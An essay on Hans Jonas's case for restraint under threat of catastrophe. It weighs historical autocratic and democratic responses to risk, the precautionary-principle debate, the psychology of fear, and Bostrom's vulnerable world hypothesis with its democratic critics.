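China once imposed the kind of restraint Jonas had in mind, and for the kind of reason he recommended, a forecast of disaster. In the late 1970s the respected missile scientist Song Jian and his colleagues calculated that China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each. *Just One Child* (2008), by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, describes how these projections helped persuade the leadership to limit most couples to one child from 1980. The leaders believed they were saving the country, and they could enforce the limit in every village.

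The forecast assumed that birth rates would stay at their earlier level, but they were already falling steeply. Chinese women had nearly six children each in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979, after a decade of often coercive campaigns for later marriage and smaller families. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them forced. Some parents aborted or abandoned daughters because they wanted a son, and by the 2000s there were about 118 boys for every 100 girls at birth. The government kept the limit until the end of 2015, long after Chinese demographers had warned that the birth rate was too low. The population has been shrinking since 2022, and the state now pays parents to have children.

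India's government rushed into a similar policy. During the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties, and officials sterilised about 8 million people in a single year, many by force or threat. In March 1977 she held an election and lost badly, partly because of the sterilisations, and the new government ended the compulsion. India's birth rate kept falling, though more slowly than China's. Both governments made the same mistake, but Indian voters could dismiss theirs, and the policy lasted two years there compared with thirty-five in China.

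### Dangerous research in secret and in public

Consumption is the hardest thing for a democracy to limit, so the comparison should also cover dangers where voters have little to give up, such as germ weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing and possessing them. Within about a year, its leaders had approved a secret expansion of their own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped to persuade them, partly because military money would let Soviet biology catch up after the damage Lysenko had done. In April 1979, the year Jonas's book came out, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and the KGB took away the hospital records. No Soviet leader admitted the truth, and Boris Yeltsin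 did so only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

American biologists dealt with a new danger very differently in the same decade. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, including several from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California, with journalists present. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier, and not to do the most dangerous ones. The federal government issued guidelines in 1976. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the research at Harvard and MIT while a panel of ordinary residents studied it, then allowed it to resume with extra safeguards. When the feared accidents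 did not happen, the federal government relaxed its rules.

This put the priority of the bad prognosis into practice without a tyrant, and the restrictions could be eased once the forecast proved too pessimistic. Restraint was also easy in this case, because only a few hundred researchers had to accept a delay, no voter lost anything, and the organisers left weapons off the agenda. Democracies have not always behaved so well. The United States secretly made biological weapons for a quarter of a century before President Nixon renounced them in 1969. Still, a press and a legislature that ask questions make it harder to hide a programme as large as the Soviet one, which secrecy allowed to continue after a treaty had banned it.

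### Where elected governments failed

Canada's northern cod fishery is almost a textbook case of what Jonas feared from democracy. The cod off Newfoundland had fed people for nearly five centuries. In 1989, after discovering that they had been overestimating the stock, government scientists advised cutting the annual catch to 125,000 tonnes. Ministers set it at 235,000 because a deeper cut would have closed fish plants in towns that had no other employer. By 1992 the stock had collapsed. The government had to ban the fishing, and some 30,000 people lost their work. A small commercial fishery reopened in 2024, although cod numbers were still far below what they had once been.

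Canada had a free press, honest officials and good scientists, so corruption and secrecy don't explain the fishery's collapse. The people who wanted the higher quota were also the ones who would suffer from the collapse, which makes the case worse than those Jonas discussed, where the victims are not yet born. Another weakness of democracies is that one election can undo what another achieved. The United States, which has emitted more carbon dioxide than any other country, has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice.

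### Autocrats who did protect something

Some autocrats have protected nature against their subjects' immediate wishes. Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) describes how Joaquín Balaguer, who dominated the Dominican Republic for most of the period from 1966 to 1996, banned commercial logging and sent the army after people who cut trees illegally. In one raid soldiers killed about a dozen loggers. The country still has a good deal of its forest. This is the closest historical example of Jonas's tyranny, but the resemblance is limited. Balaguer guarded the forests of one country, partly to protect the dams that supplied living Dominicans with electricity. No ruler has ever held down the consumption of a rich population for the benefit of people living centuries later, so nobody can measure how well such a ruler would do.

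Haiti, which shares the island, was also a dictatorship for much of that time. François Duvalier and his son ruled it from 1957 to 1986 and showed no interest in its forests, which largely disappeared. Haiti was also poorer, drier and more crowded, so the Duvaliers' rule does not explain all of the difference in forest cover. But broader evidence suggests that the individual ruler matters more in an autocracy than in a democracy. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, in "Do Leaders Matter?" (2005), examined 57 national leaders who died in office of illness or accident. Economic growth often changed markedly, for better or worse, after an autocrat died, while the death of a democratic leader made no detectable difference. The study measured growth rather than restraint, but if the same holds for forests and germs, people who give up elections in the hope of a ruler like Balaguer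 risk getting one like Duvalier instead.

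## The priority rule tested: the precaution debate from 1992

While Jonas was still asking how a democracy could protect the future, elected governments were adopting the precautionary principle, which is milder than his own rule. The principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against serious harm before the science is settled. Lawyers and philosophers have examined it closely since the 1990s, and most of the problems they found also affect Jonas's priority of the bad prognosis.

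### From Jonas to Rio and Brussels

According to Dinneen, scholars generally accept that Jonas laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle. The dates suggest that the principle did not come directly from his book, because West Germany wrote *Vorsorge* (care taken in advance) into its clean-air law in 1974, five years before the book appeared. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand Guillaume, 2019) points out that Jonas never used the legal term *Vorsorgeprinzip*. He wrote of *Vorsicht*, the everyday German word for caution. His popularity probably helped the public accept the precautionary principle, but his priority rule differs from it a good deal.

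The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This rules out the excuse, which Jonas had complained about, that too little is known to give up a present benefit. But it doesn't give the bad forecast priority, since a government can accept Principle 15 and still decide that a measure costs too much.

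Other parts of the Rio Declaration come closer to Jonas's concerns. In Principle 8, governments agreed to reduce unsustainable consumption and promote "appropriate demographic policies". But in Principle 10, they agreed that citizens should take part in environmental decisions and have access to what officials know about hazards, a promise that, if kept, would prevent a government from ruling by a noble lie.

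The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explained how officials should apply a principle that the European treaties mentioned but did not define.

| | Jonas, 1979 | Rio Declaration, 1992 | European Commission, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Humanity's existence or essence | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | The environment, or human, animal or plant health |
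| Evidence needed | A serious forecast, or in places a mere possibility | A threat, without full certainty | A scientific evaluation that leaves the risk uncertain |
| Role of costs | None | Measures must be cost-effective | Officials compare acting with not acting |
| How long it lasts | Permanently | Not stated | While the evidence is incomplete and the risk seems too high |
| Who decides | Not stated | States, according to their capabilities | Political authorities, after involving interested parties |

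The European Commission wrote that measures must not aim at zero risk, though it accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only response. Officials may also fund research or warn the public. They should consider the views of a minority of scientists if those scientists are credible. Under this approach, scientists assess the evidence and politicians decide how much risk society will accept, which answers the question of who separates serious forecasts from fantasies.

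Jonas's 1987 proposal to forbid certain technologies until a legislature approves them also has a counterpart in European law. Consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but the EU's summary on EUR-Lex, *The precautionary principle*, lists medicines, pesticides and food additives as exceptions. France went further in 2005 and put the principle into its constitution, though its version calls for provisional measures in proportion to the risk.

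Guillaume thinks the word "provisional" marks the deepest difference. European officials expect research to reduce the uncertainty, and then they can relax or tighten a measure. Jonas thought some uncertainty about large technologies would never go away. Guillaume finds the legal principle too weak for the dangers it is supposed to meet, but concedes that nobody has worked out how a democracy would put Jonas's stricter ethics into practice.

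Some versions of the principle are stricter. Under the World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, activities should not proceed if their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, added that an activity's proponents should bear the burden of proof. Critics have mostly attacked these stricter versions, which are also the closest to Jonas's view.

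### Sunstein's objection that every option is risky

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein had few objections to the Rio version. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that strong precaution is incoherent because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. If a government holds back a new drug until it is certain the drug is safe, it protects some patients from side effects and lets others die of the disease. A rule against creating any serious risk therefore forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. Jonas cannot reply that the government merely let the untreated patients die, because he counted omissions as actions.

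Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. A vivid recent disaster makes one danger easy to imagine, people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, and many assume that nature is benign. Strong emotion also makes people neglect probability. In one experiment he discussed, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 for a 1 per cent chance and $18 for a 99 per cent chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the median answers were $7 and $10, so probability had much less effect.

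Such neglect can cause deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove long distances instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result.

These findings do not refute the heuristics of fear, since someone can learn from dread what they value and then check how likely the danger is, but they are more damaging to the priority rule. Jonas asked governments to deliberately treat a small chance of something terrible almost as if it were certain, as the people facing the shock did without thinking. He could answer that extinction is far graver than an electric shock, and that ignoring a small chance of it would be worse than treating it as almost certain.

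Sunstein, the best-known critic of precaution, accepted part of this answer. In the same book he proposed a limited version of precaution, an "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases where the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. Under this principle, governments should try to eliminate that outcome while considering the costs and any dangers that doing so creates.

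### Manson's objection to mere possibility

In "Formulating the Precautionary Principle" (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson examined what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires people to prevent an activity that might cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. Someone could invoke the rule against burning fossil fuels, because the resulting warming might be catastrophic. But deep cuts in emissions might also cause a depression, then political unrest, then an arms race and a nuclear war. That sequence is far-fetched, but because it is possible, the rule forbids the cuts as well as the burning of fossil fuels.

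Manson compared the rule with Pascal's wager. There might be a different God from Pascal's, one who rewards honest doubters and punishes people who believe out of self-interest. If bare possibilities count, both belief and doubt could bring an infinite reward, so the wager gives no reason to choose one over the other. Jonas's ban on bets that could end in nothingness has the same problem, because refusing a bet could end in nothingness too. The objection defeats his stricter wording, which counted mere possibilities, but not his demand for serious and sufficiently founded forecasts.

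### Gardiner, Buchak and Steel

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say exactly when looking at the worst case is reasonable. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he drew on conditions that John Rawls had set for judging options by their worst outcomes, as maximin does:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
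- The other options have outcomes they could not accept.
- They consider only realistic outcomes.

The last condition is a reply to Manson, because it excludes his scenario in which a carbon tax leads to nuclear war. Gardiner thought climate change could plausibly meet all four conditions. Rich people can live well on somewhat less, a collapse of the climate would be intolerable, and nobody can reliably calculate its probability. A deadly disease with a risky cure does not meet the conditions, because the patients care very much about the gain.

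Gardiner's principle would have given Jonas a much better rule, but a narrower one. Jonas forbade risking humanity for any benefit, whether or not people knew the odds, while Gardiner's principle no longer applies once scientists have good probabilities. Someone also has to decide which outcomes are realistic, which is hard without a rough idea of how likely they are. A reply to Gardiner, *There is no core to precaution* (2009), disputes that any single principle captures what people mean by precaution. Its example is the safety practices of navigators, which are so varied that nobody can rank them from weak to strong.

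In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the Princeton philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Ambiguity-averse people are pessimistic because they don't know the probabilities, while risk-avoidant people give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know them. Buchak thinks risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. It also seems closer to Jonas's view, since he objected to gambling with humanity whether or not the odds were known.

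Buchak's theory can give bad forecasts extra weight without letting them override everything else. One simple way is to square the probability of the good outcome. A 99.9 per cent chance of survival then counts as about 99.8 per cent, which doubles the weight of the 0.1 per cent chance of extinction. In the earlier example of a cure that might kill everyone, this reduces the net gain from 92 million lives to 84 million, counting only people now alive. A moderately cautious person would still use the cure, but a sufficiently cautious one would not.

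Daniel Steel answered Sunstein most directly, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He required that a precaution be judged by the same standard as the risk it is meant to prevent. If a government bans an activity because scientists can describe a plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe, the government must check whether they can do the same for the ban. If they can, it has to require stronger evidence or a more serious threatened harm before it acts, and apply the new standard to both the activity and the ban. Among the precautions that pass, it should prefer the cheaper ones.

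Steel's test shows that precaution need not lead to the paralysis Sunstein describes. Scientists understand how carbon dioxide warms the planet, and they know of no comparable mechanism by which a modest carbon tax would end civilisation, so the test allows the tax but not unlimited burning of fossil fuels. The test is less helpful when the evidence of catastrophe is about equally good on both sides.

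### A choice with catastrophe on both sides

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro described such a choice in *Nature*. An asteroid ten kilometres wide, like the one that wiped out most dinosaurs, hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. People could build spacecraft to push such asteroids aside, but whoever can steer an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer one towards it. Sagan and Ostro feared that misuse might be the greater danger. In 2022 NASA showed that changing an asteroid's orbit is possible by crashing a spacecraft into a small one.

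Suppose that any such impact would end humanity, and that without the technology, the chance of one in the next century is about 1 in 1 million. Suppose also that the technology would prevent every natural impact, but a government or a terrorist group might misuse it. Geologists can estimate the chance of a natural impact from craters. Nobody has comparable evidence about misuse, so the table shows a low guess, a high guess, and a case in which people know only that the true value is between them.

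| Principle | Misuse risk of 1 in 2 million | Misuse risk of 1 in 200,000 | Somewhere between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas's axiom | Forbids both options | Forbids both options | Forbids both options |
| Choose the smallest chance of catastrophe | Develop | Forgo | Depends on the best estimate |
| Assume the highest credible risk | Develop | Forgo | Forgo |
| Developers must prove safety | Forgo | Forgo | Forgo |

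Jonas's axiom forbids both building the technology and leaving the planet undefended, because each risks humanity's existence. Each option also has a bad prognosis, so giving priority to the bad prognosis does not settle the choice, and his rule needs a further principle to yield an answer.

Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) recommends maximising the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. This is the natural successor to Jonas's rule, since it gives humanity's survival the same importance, but it depends entirely on probabilities. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) formally defended judging each option by the least favourable probabilities one takes seriously. This fits Jonas's maxim of favouring the bad when in doubt, but it lets a frightening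 guess outweigh a solid estimate. The Wingspread rule is easier to apply, but in the first column's case it leaves humanity with twice as much risk as necessary.

Another option is to delay the decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has a value of its own when a step is irreversible and people expect to learn more. Astronomers can search for asteroids without building anything that could move them. If they find 95 per cent of the large ones decades before any impact, people can build the spacecraft when they need them. The remaining risk is about 5 per cent of 1 in 1 million, or 1 in 20 million, which is lower than under either of the other options.

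Sagan and Ostro also wanted the search to come first. Taken literally, Jonas's axiom forbids even this, since the risk is still not zero. But his advice to be watchful at the beginning, while people are still free, supports it well. Waiting works here because people usually have plenty of warning before a large asteroid hits. With a new virus they may have almost none, and then they have to compare the two dangers.

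### The prophecy that prevents itself

All these rules require forecasts, and it is hard to check whether a warning worked. Jonas said that alarmists may deserve credit for having been wrong, because they warn of a disaster in order to prevent it. But a disaster can also fail to happen because the alarm was false or because people were lucky. If every failed prediction could be a successful warning, no outcome can count against the alarmist.

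Many predictions of disaster have failed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming among the disasters that were supposed to end civilisation, and suggests that fear of AI belongs to the same tradition. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record a correct forecast of extinction. It is stronger evidence against forecasts of lesser disasters. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines occurred, but not on that scale, largely because farmers in Asia planted new varieties of wheat and rice. Plant breeders had started that work long before his book, so his warning did not prompt it.

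People can often tell such cases apart by looking at what the warning changed. Scientists know the warnings about the ozone layer were sound because they can measure the chemicals and test how they destroy ozone. The case of the millennium bug is less clear. A Project Syndicate commentator called that scare a con, or at least a serious mistake, which had cost the United States an estimated $300 billion. Italy and South Korea prepared much less and also had few failures, which suggests some of the money was wasted. But they used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, so their experience does not show what would have happened if nobody had prepared.

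Forecasters can make their forecasts easier to check by stating what will happen if people do nothing, and which early signs should appear. Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, gives the example of Bison futé, the French traffic service. It announces the jams that will form if drivers keep to their plans, and nobody calls the forecast false when drivers leave earlier and the road stays clear. Most of Jonas's problem disappears if a prophecy of doom is a conditional forecast of this kind.

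Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who teaches at Stanford, thinks that a conditional warning is too weak to move people. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he argues that people fail to act because they do not believe what they know, whereas the precautionary principle blames uncertainty. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, to whom war had seemed both probable and impossible until Germany declared it in 1914. Dupuy also objects that the principle works only when people know that they are uncertain. The chemists who introduced ozone-destroying refrigerants around 1930 had no doubts that would have prompted caution. This objection applies equally to Jonas's rule, because somebody must predict the harm before the rule can be used.

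Dupuy's remedy is "enlightened doomsaying", which asks people to treat the future as fixed and to look back at the present from after the catastrophe. People ordinarily picture the future as a branching tree and assume they will end up on a branch without a disaster. Dupuy illustrates his approach with a story from the philosopher Günther Anders, which *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022) retells. Noah dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that he is grieving for them, because the day after tomorrow the flood will already have happened. That evening people come to help him build the ark, so that his prophecy will become false.

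A fixed future cannot contain a disaster that people go on to prevent, so Dupuy looks for a prediction that remains true after people have reacted to it. French economic planners made such a prediction after the war by publishing a picture of growth attractive and credible enough that firms invested and made it come true. For a catastrophe, Dupuy proposes an image of the future terrible and believable enough to make people prevent the catastrophe, "barring an accident". He gives the accident a very small weight, ε (epsilon). The catastrophe therefore remains part of the future and continues to frighten people, so prevention works with weight 1 − ε. If ε were zero, people would have nothing left to fear and prevention would stop working. His model is the Cold War, in which repeated near misses may have kept leaders careful.

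People who think a danger has gone do stop guarding against it, but one can accept this without believing that the future is fixed. A factory that has had no fires still holds fire drills, and its workers can understand why without a new theory of time. A small ε is also dangerous if it persists. Dupuy denies that it is an ordinary probability, but if it behaved like one and stood at 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 years would be about 37 per cent. Jonas's axiom would forbid relying on an arrangement with that risk.

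Corry Shores, who wrote *Diabolical Diagramming*, objects on practical grounds that doomsaying works only if nearly everyone adopts it, including powerful people who profit from the present course, and that their control over the future may itself discourage everyone else. Dupuy knows that certainty can paralyse people. He criticises the French "collapsologists", one of whom, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that global society was certain to collapse by about 2030. Dupuy thinks such forecasts discourage action, just as complacency does. Whether his own doomsaying would avoid this depends on how people respond to fear, which psychologists have studied for decades.

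### What fear does to people and to voters

The largest review, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), combined 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages had a moderate effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and the reviewers found no conditions under which they backfired. The messages worked better when they included advice on what people could do, and when they encouraged a single act, such as getting a test, rather than a repeated one.

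Other reviewers are less optimistic. Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000) found that strong fear combined with little confidence in the remedy produced the most defensive reactions, such as denying the danger. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) looked only at experiments that varied both the threat and people's confidence that they could deal with it, and found that threats changed behaviour only where that confidence was high. These results are awkward for Jonas, who wanted lasting restraint but admitted he had no acceptable remedy for overconsumption or population growth.

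Most of these experiments concerned dangers to the person reading the message, such as smoking. Jonas meant a fear on behalf of others, and a study of climate change by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) comes closer to testing it. They tried 11 short treatments on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy information about the climate raised people's willingness to share a message on social media by 12 percentage points, more than any other treatment. Writing a letter to a child who would read it as an adult raised support for climate policies the most, but only by about 2.6 points. No treatment made people do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several made them do less. The letter resembles the act of imagination that Jonas called a duty, so its effect gives him slight support. The results also suggest that frightened people more readily pass on a warning than make an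 effort themselves.

Even a fear that moves people can make them judge badly. In *The Monarchy of Fear* (2018), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum traced fear back to the helpless infant, who can get what it needs only by making others serve it. She argued that fear in adults keeps some of this self-absorption, narrowing their concern to themselves and those close to them and making them look for a protector or somebody to blame. Democracy requires citizens to listen to opponents and trust them to accept defeat, and frightened people find both difficult.

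In experiments on disease, terrorism, immigration and climate change, reported in *Anxious Politics* (2015), the political scientists Bethany Albertson and Shana Kushner Gadarian found some evidence for this. Anxious people looked for more information, as Jonas would have hoped, but paid most attention to whatever was threatening. They also trusted experts on the danger more and became more willing to support protective policies, including some that restricted civil liberties. This is good if the experts deserve that trust and the policies deserve that support, but anxious people are not in a good position to judge whether they do.

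Jonas could reply that Nussbaum is describing Hobbes's fear for oneself, whereas he wanted citizens to cultivate fear for future generations. The two do differ, since a parent's fear for a child is not selfish. But a politician who warns of catastrophe cannot choose which fear the audience will feel, and Jonas said that fear for oneself comes more easily. The literary scholar Tyler Austin Harper adds, in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, that apocalyptic fears draw on the belief that people are violent and selfish by nature. Voters who believe this will not expect their neighbours to accept limits voluntarily, and may come to want a ruler who imposes them.

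Nussbaum's argument and the experiments give democracies a reason to wait before deciding how to respond to a frightening forecast, but not to ignore it. The moratorium that Jonas proposed in 1987 would provide this delay for a new technology. But when the harm is already under way, a delay lets it continue, and voters may have to decide while they are still afraid.

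## Central control and its democratic critics, from 2019

Some inventions might leave frightened voters no time to judge a forecast. Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, used this possibility to argue that humanity may one day need constant surveillance and something close to a world government. He was writing mainly for people who study existential risks, the dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. They rarely mention Jonas, but they have argued about his dilemma ever since.

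### The urn of inventions

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are harmful or mixed. They cannot put a ball back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided black balls only by luck, since they have not been especially careful about what they invent.

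Bostrom's main example starts from the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. The American government might have banned nuclear physics, but it could not have explained the ban without revealing the secret, and physicists who had lost their jobs would have speculated about the reason. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, after a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for possessing them.

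Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is today's, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population condemn. No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that it is false.

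He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's imagined case | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy, and a few people want it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops people before they act |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to do something destructive | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance |
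| 2b | Very many people each do slight harm for ordinary reasons | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3 | Global governance |
| 0 | People go ahead with something whose danger they have missed | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if those who come later are cautious too |

Stopping all invention would prevent new vulnerabilities, but Bostrom considers it unrealistic and thinks it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Changing people's motives would help little against type 1 vulnerabilities, because one person intent on destruction may be enough to cause a catastrophe. He thinks halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He therefore concludes that a general solution needs both preventive policing and global governance.

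Bostrom imagines a form of policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings, and officials watch anyone who seems suspicious and can send a drone or the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He also thinks governments might have to build the system before they need it, because a blogger could explain a new way to cause mass destruction within a week of the research being published. They could leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later ruler could turn on.

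The system would work least well against the worst weapons. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, whatever the penalty. In a population of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, at least eight would still succeed. Humanity could survive the loss of eight cities, but not eight releases of a virus that kills nearly everyone. Bostrom requires almost perfect policing, but he points out that even well-run states have never managed to prevent murder. People could give up their privacy for protection and still be exposed to these weapons.

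### How far Bostrom repeats Jonas

Bostrom called his hypothesis one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but he said he had not weighed it against the opposing reasons and did not conclude that governments should build such a system. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority persecute people with unusual lives or opinions. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no other country would be left as an example of a different way to live. He suggested designing the system so that several independent parties had to agree before anyone could use it. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's argument, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

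Like Jonas, Bostrom thinks that ordinary politics will probably respond too late, and he looks for a power that could make everyone stop. He also puts success before legitimacy. He writes that, for his hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency. The ban on nuclear physics, which no government could explain, resembles the noble lie, though it would mean keeping a secret rather than telling people something false.

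Bostrom's police would stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, whereas Jonas's tyranny would make a majority give up things it wanted. Voters have good reason to support a force that catches people building bombs, and Bostrom expects that they would demand one after losing a few cities. Jonas's problem is closest to what Bostrom calls type 2b, where many people each do slight harm. Bostrom says nobody needs to watch individuals in that case, because emissions accumulate slowly and governments can punish polluters afterwards. The hard part is getting states to agree. His argument for total surveillance therefore does not cover consumption, the danger that led Jonas to consider tyranny.

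Bostrom and Jonas also differ on what control is for. Bostrom wants it to make continued invention safe, while Jonas wanted people to invent more cautiously and consume less. Bostrom also takes probability into account, saying that his reason for central control is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is likely. Both urge early action, but of opposite kinds. In 1987 Jonas wanted people to restrain themselves in time so that an emergency would not bring tyranny. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system designed carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one that frightened governments would build in a crisis.

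### Who decides what counts as a risk

Before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven, near New York, in 2000, some people feared that it might destroy the planet, like the physics experiment in Bostrom's example. They thought it might produce strangelets, hypothetical particles that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. One group of physicists offered reassurance by arguing that the chance of this was below 1 in 50 million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that with 6 billion people alive, a risk at that limit meant an expected 120 deaths. He objected that the personal views of a few scientists whom the laboratories' managers had chosen to consult had settled how much risk everyone else should bear.

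*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) raised a similar objection to the whole study of existential risk. Carla Zoe Cremer worked in the field at Bostrom's institute, and Luke Kemp at its counterpart in Cambridge. They argued that a small group's values had shaped the field's idea of catastrophe. Many of its best-known writers combined total utilitarianism and longtermism with transhumanism, the view that people should explore becoming enhanced, "posthuman" beings. Bostrom's earlier definition of existential risk included any permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology. Jonas would have considered it a success if people lived sustainably and as equals for a billion years without major technical progress, but by Bostrom's definition that would be an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war.

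The two critics wanted researchers to study what could cause extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having. They also wanted citizens' assemblies and a wider public to consider policies against catastrophe. They gave three reasons: humanity's future concerns everyone, varied groups judge hard questions better, and people who would suffer from an extreme measure are likely to block it.

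In a later version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) discuss how governments have used fear to gain power. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and because of nuclear weapons, it came to let the president alone order an attack that could kill tens of millions. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency powers, after accounting for the size of the disaster. This correlation doesn't show that the powers caused the deaths, since a government that is losing control may turn to such powers. But the history supports their warning that a ruler could use Bostrom's argument without his reservations.

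On technology, Cremer and Kemp are closer to Jonas than Bostrom is. They agree with Jonas that people could do without some inventions, and they ask why researchers so readily assume that nobody can stop a dangerous one. They point to the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research. Bostrom agrees with Jonas on a different point, that somebody may need exceptional power.

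In a post about the paper, Cremer (2021) wrote that some senior colleagues had tried to prevent its publication because they feared offending wealthy donors. Several funders replied publicly that they welcomed such criticism. One commenter complained that the paper often asserted its case instead of arguing for it, and that it ignored how hard it is to give future generations a part in democratic decisions. The second complaint is serious, because even an assembly that perfectly represented the living would leave out most of the people whom an extinction would affect. Longtermists can say that their small field is trying to make up for this, but that entitles them only to argue for future people and does not give them the right to decide for everyone.

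Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, use existential risk to question democracy. They argue that the people in Rawls's thought experiment, who don't know which generation they belong to, would badly want to avoid extinction and would know that voters are often ignorant, irrational and short-termist. They compare democracy to a horse with three legs in casts. The other horses may be in worse shape, but someone who hasn't seen them shouldn't bet on this one for every race. Porter and Gibbons conclude that justice may not require equal votes, and that societies should be free to experiment with other systems. They would keep freedom of conscience and other basic rights, so their argument doesn't permit the kind of tyranny Jonas considered.

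Porter and Gibbons acknowledge that today's democracies arguably perform better than today's other regimes. Their case, like Jonas's case for tyranny, has the weakness of resting on systems that nobody has tried. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as democracy. Porter and Gibbons consider government by citizens chosen by lot undemocratic because it lacks equal votes, whereas Hélène Landemore, on whom Cremer and Kemp rely, considers it a purer form of democracy. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, find that longtermism conflicts with legitimacy and democracy less than it first seems to.

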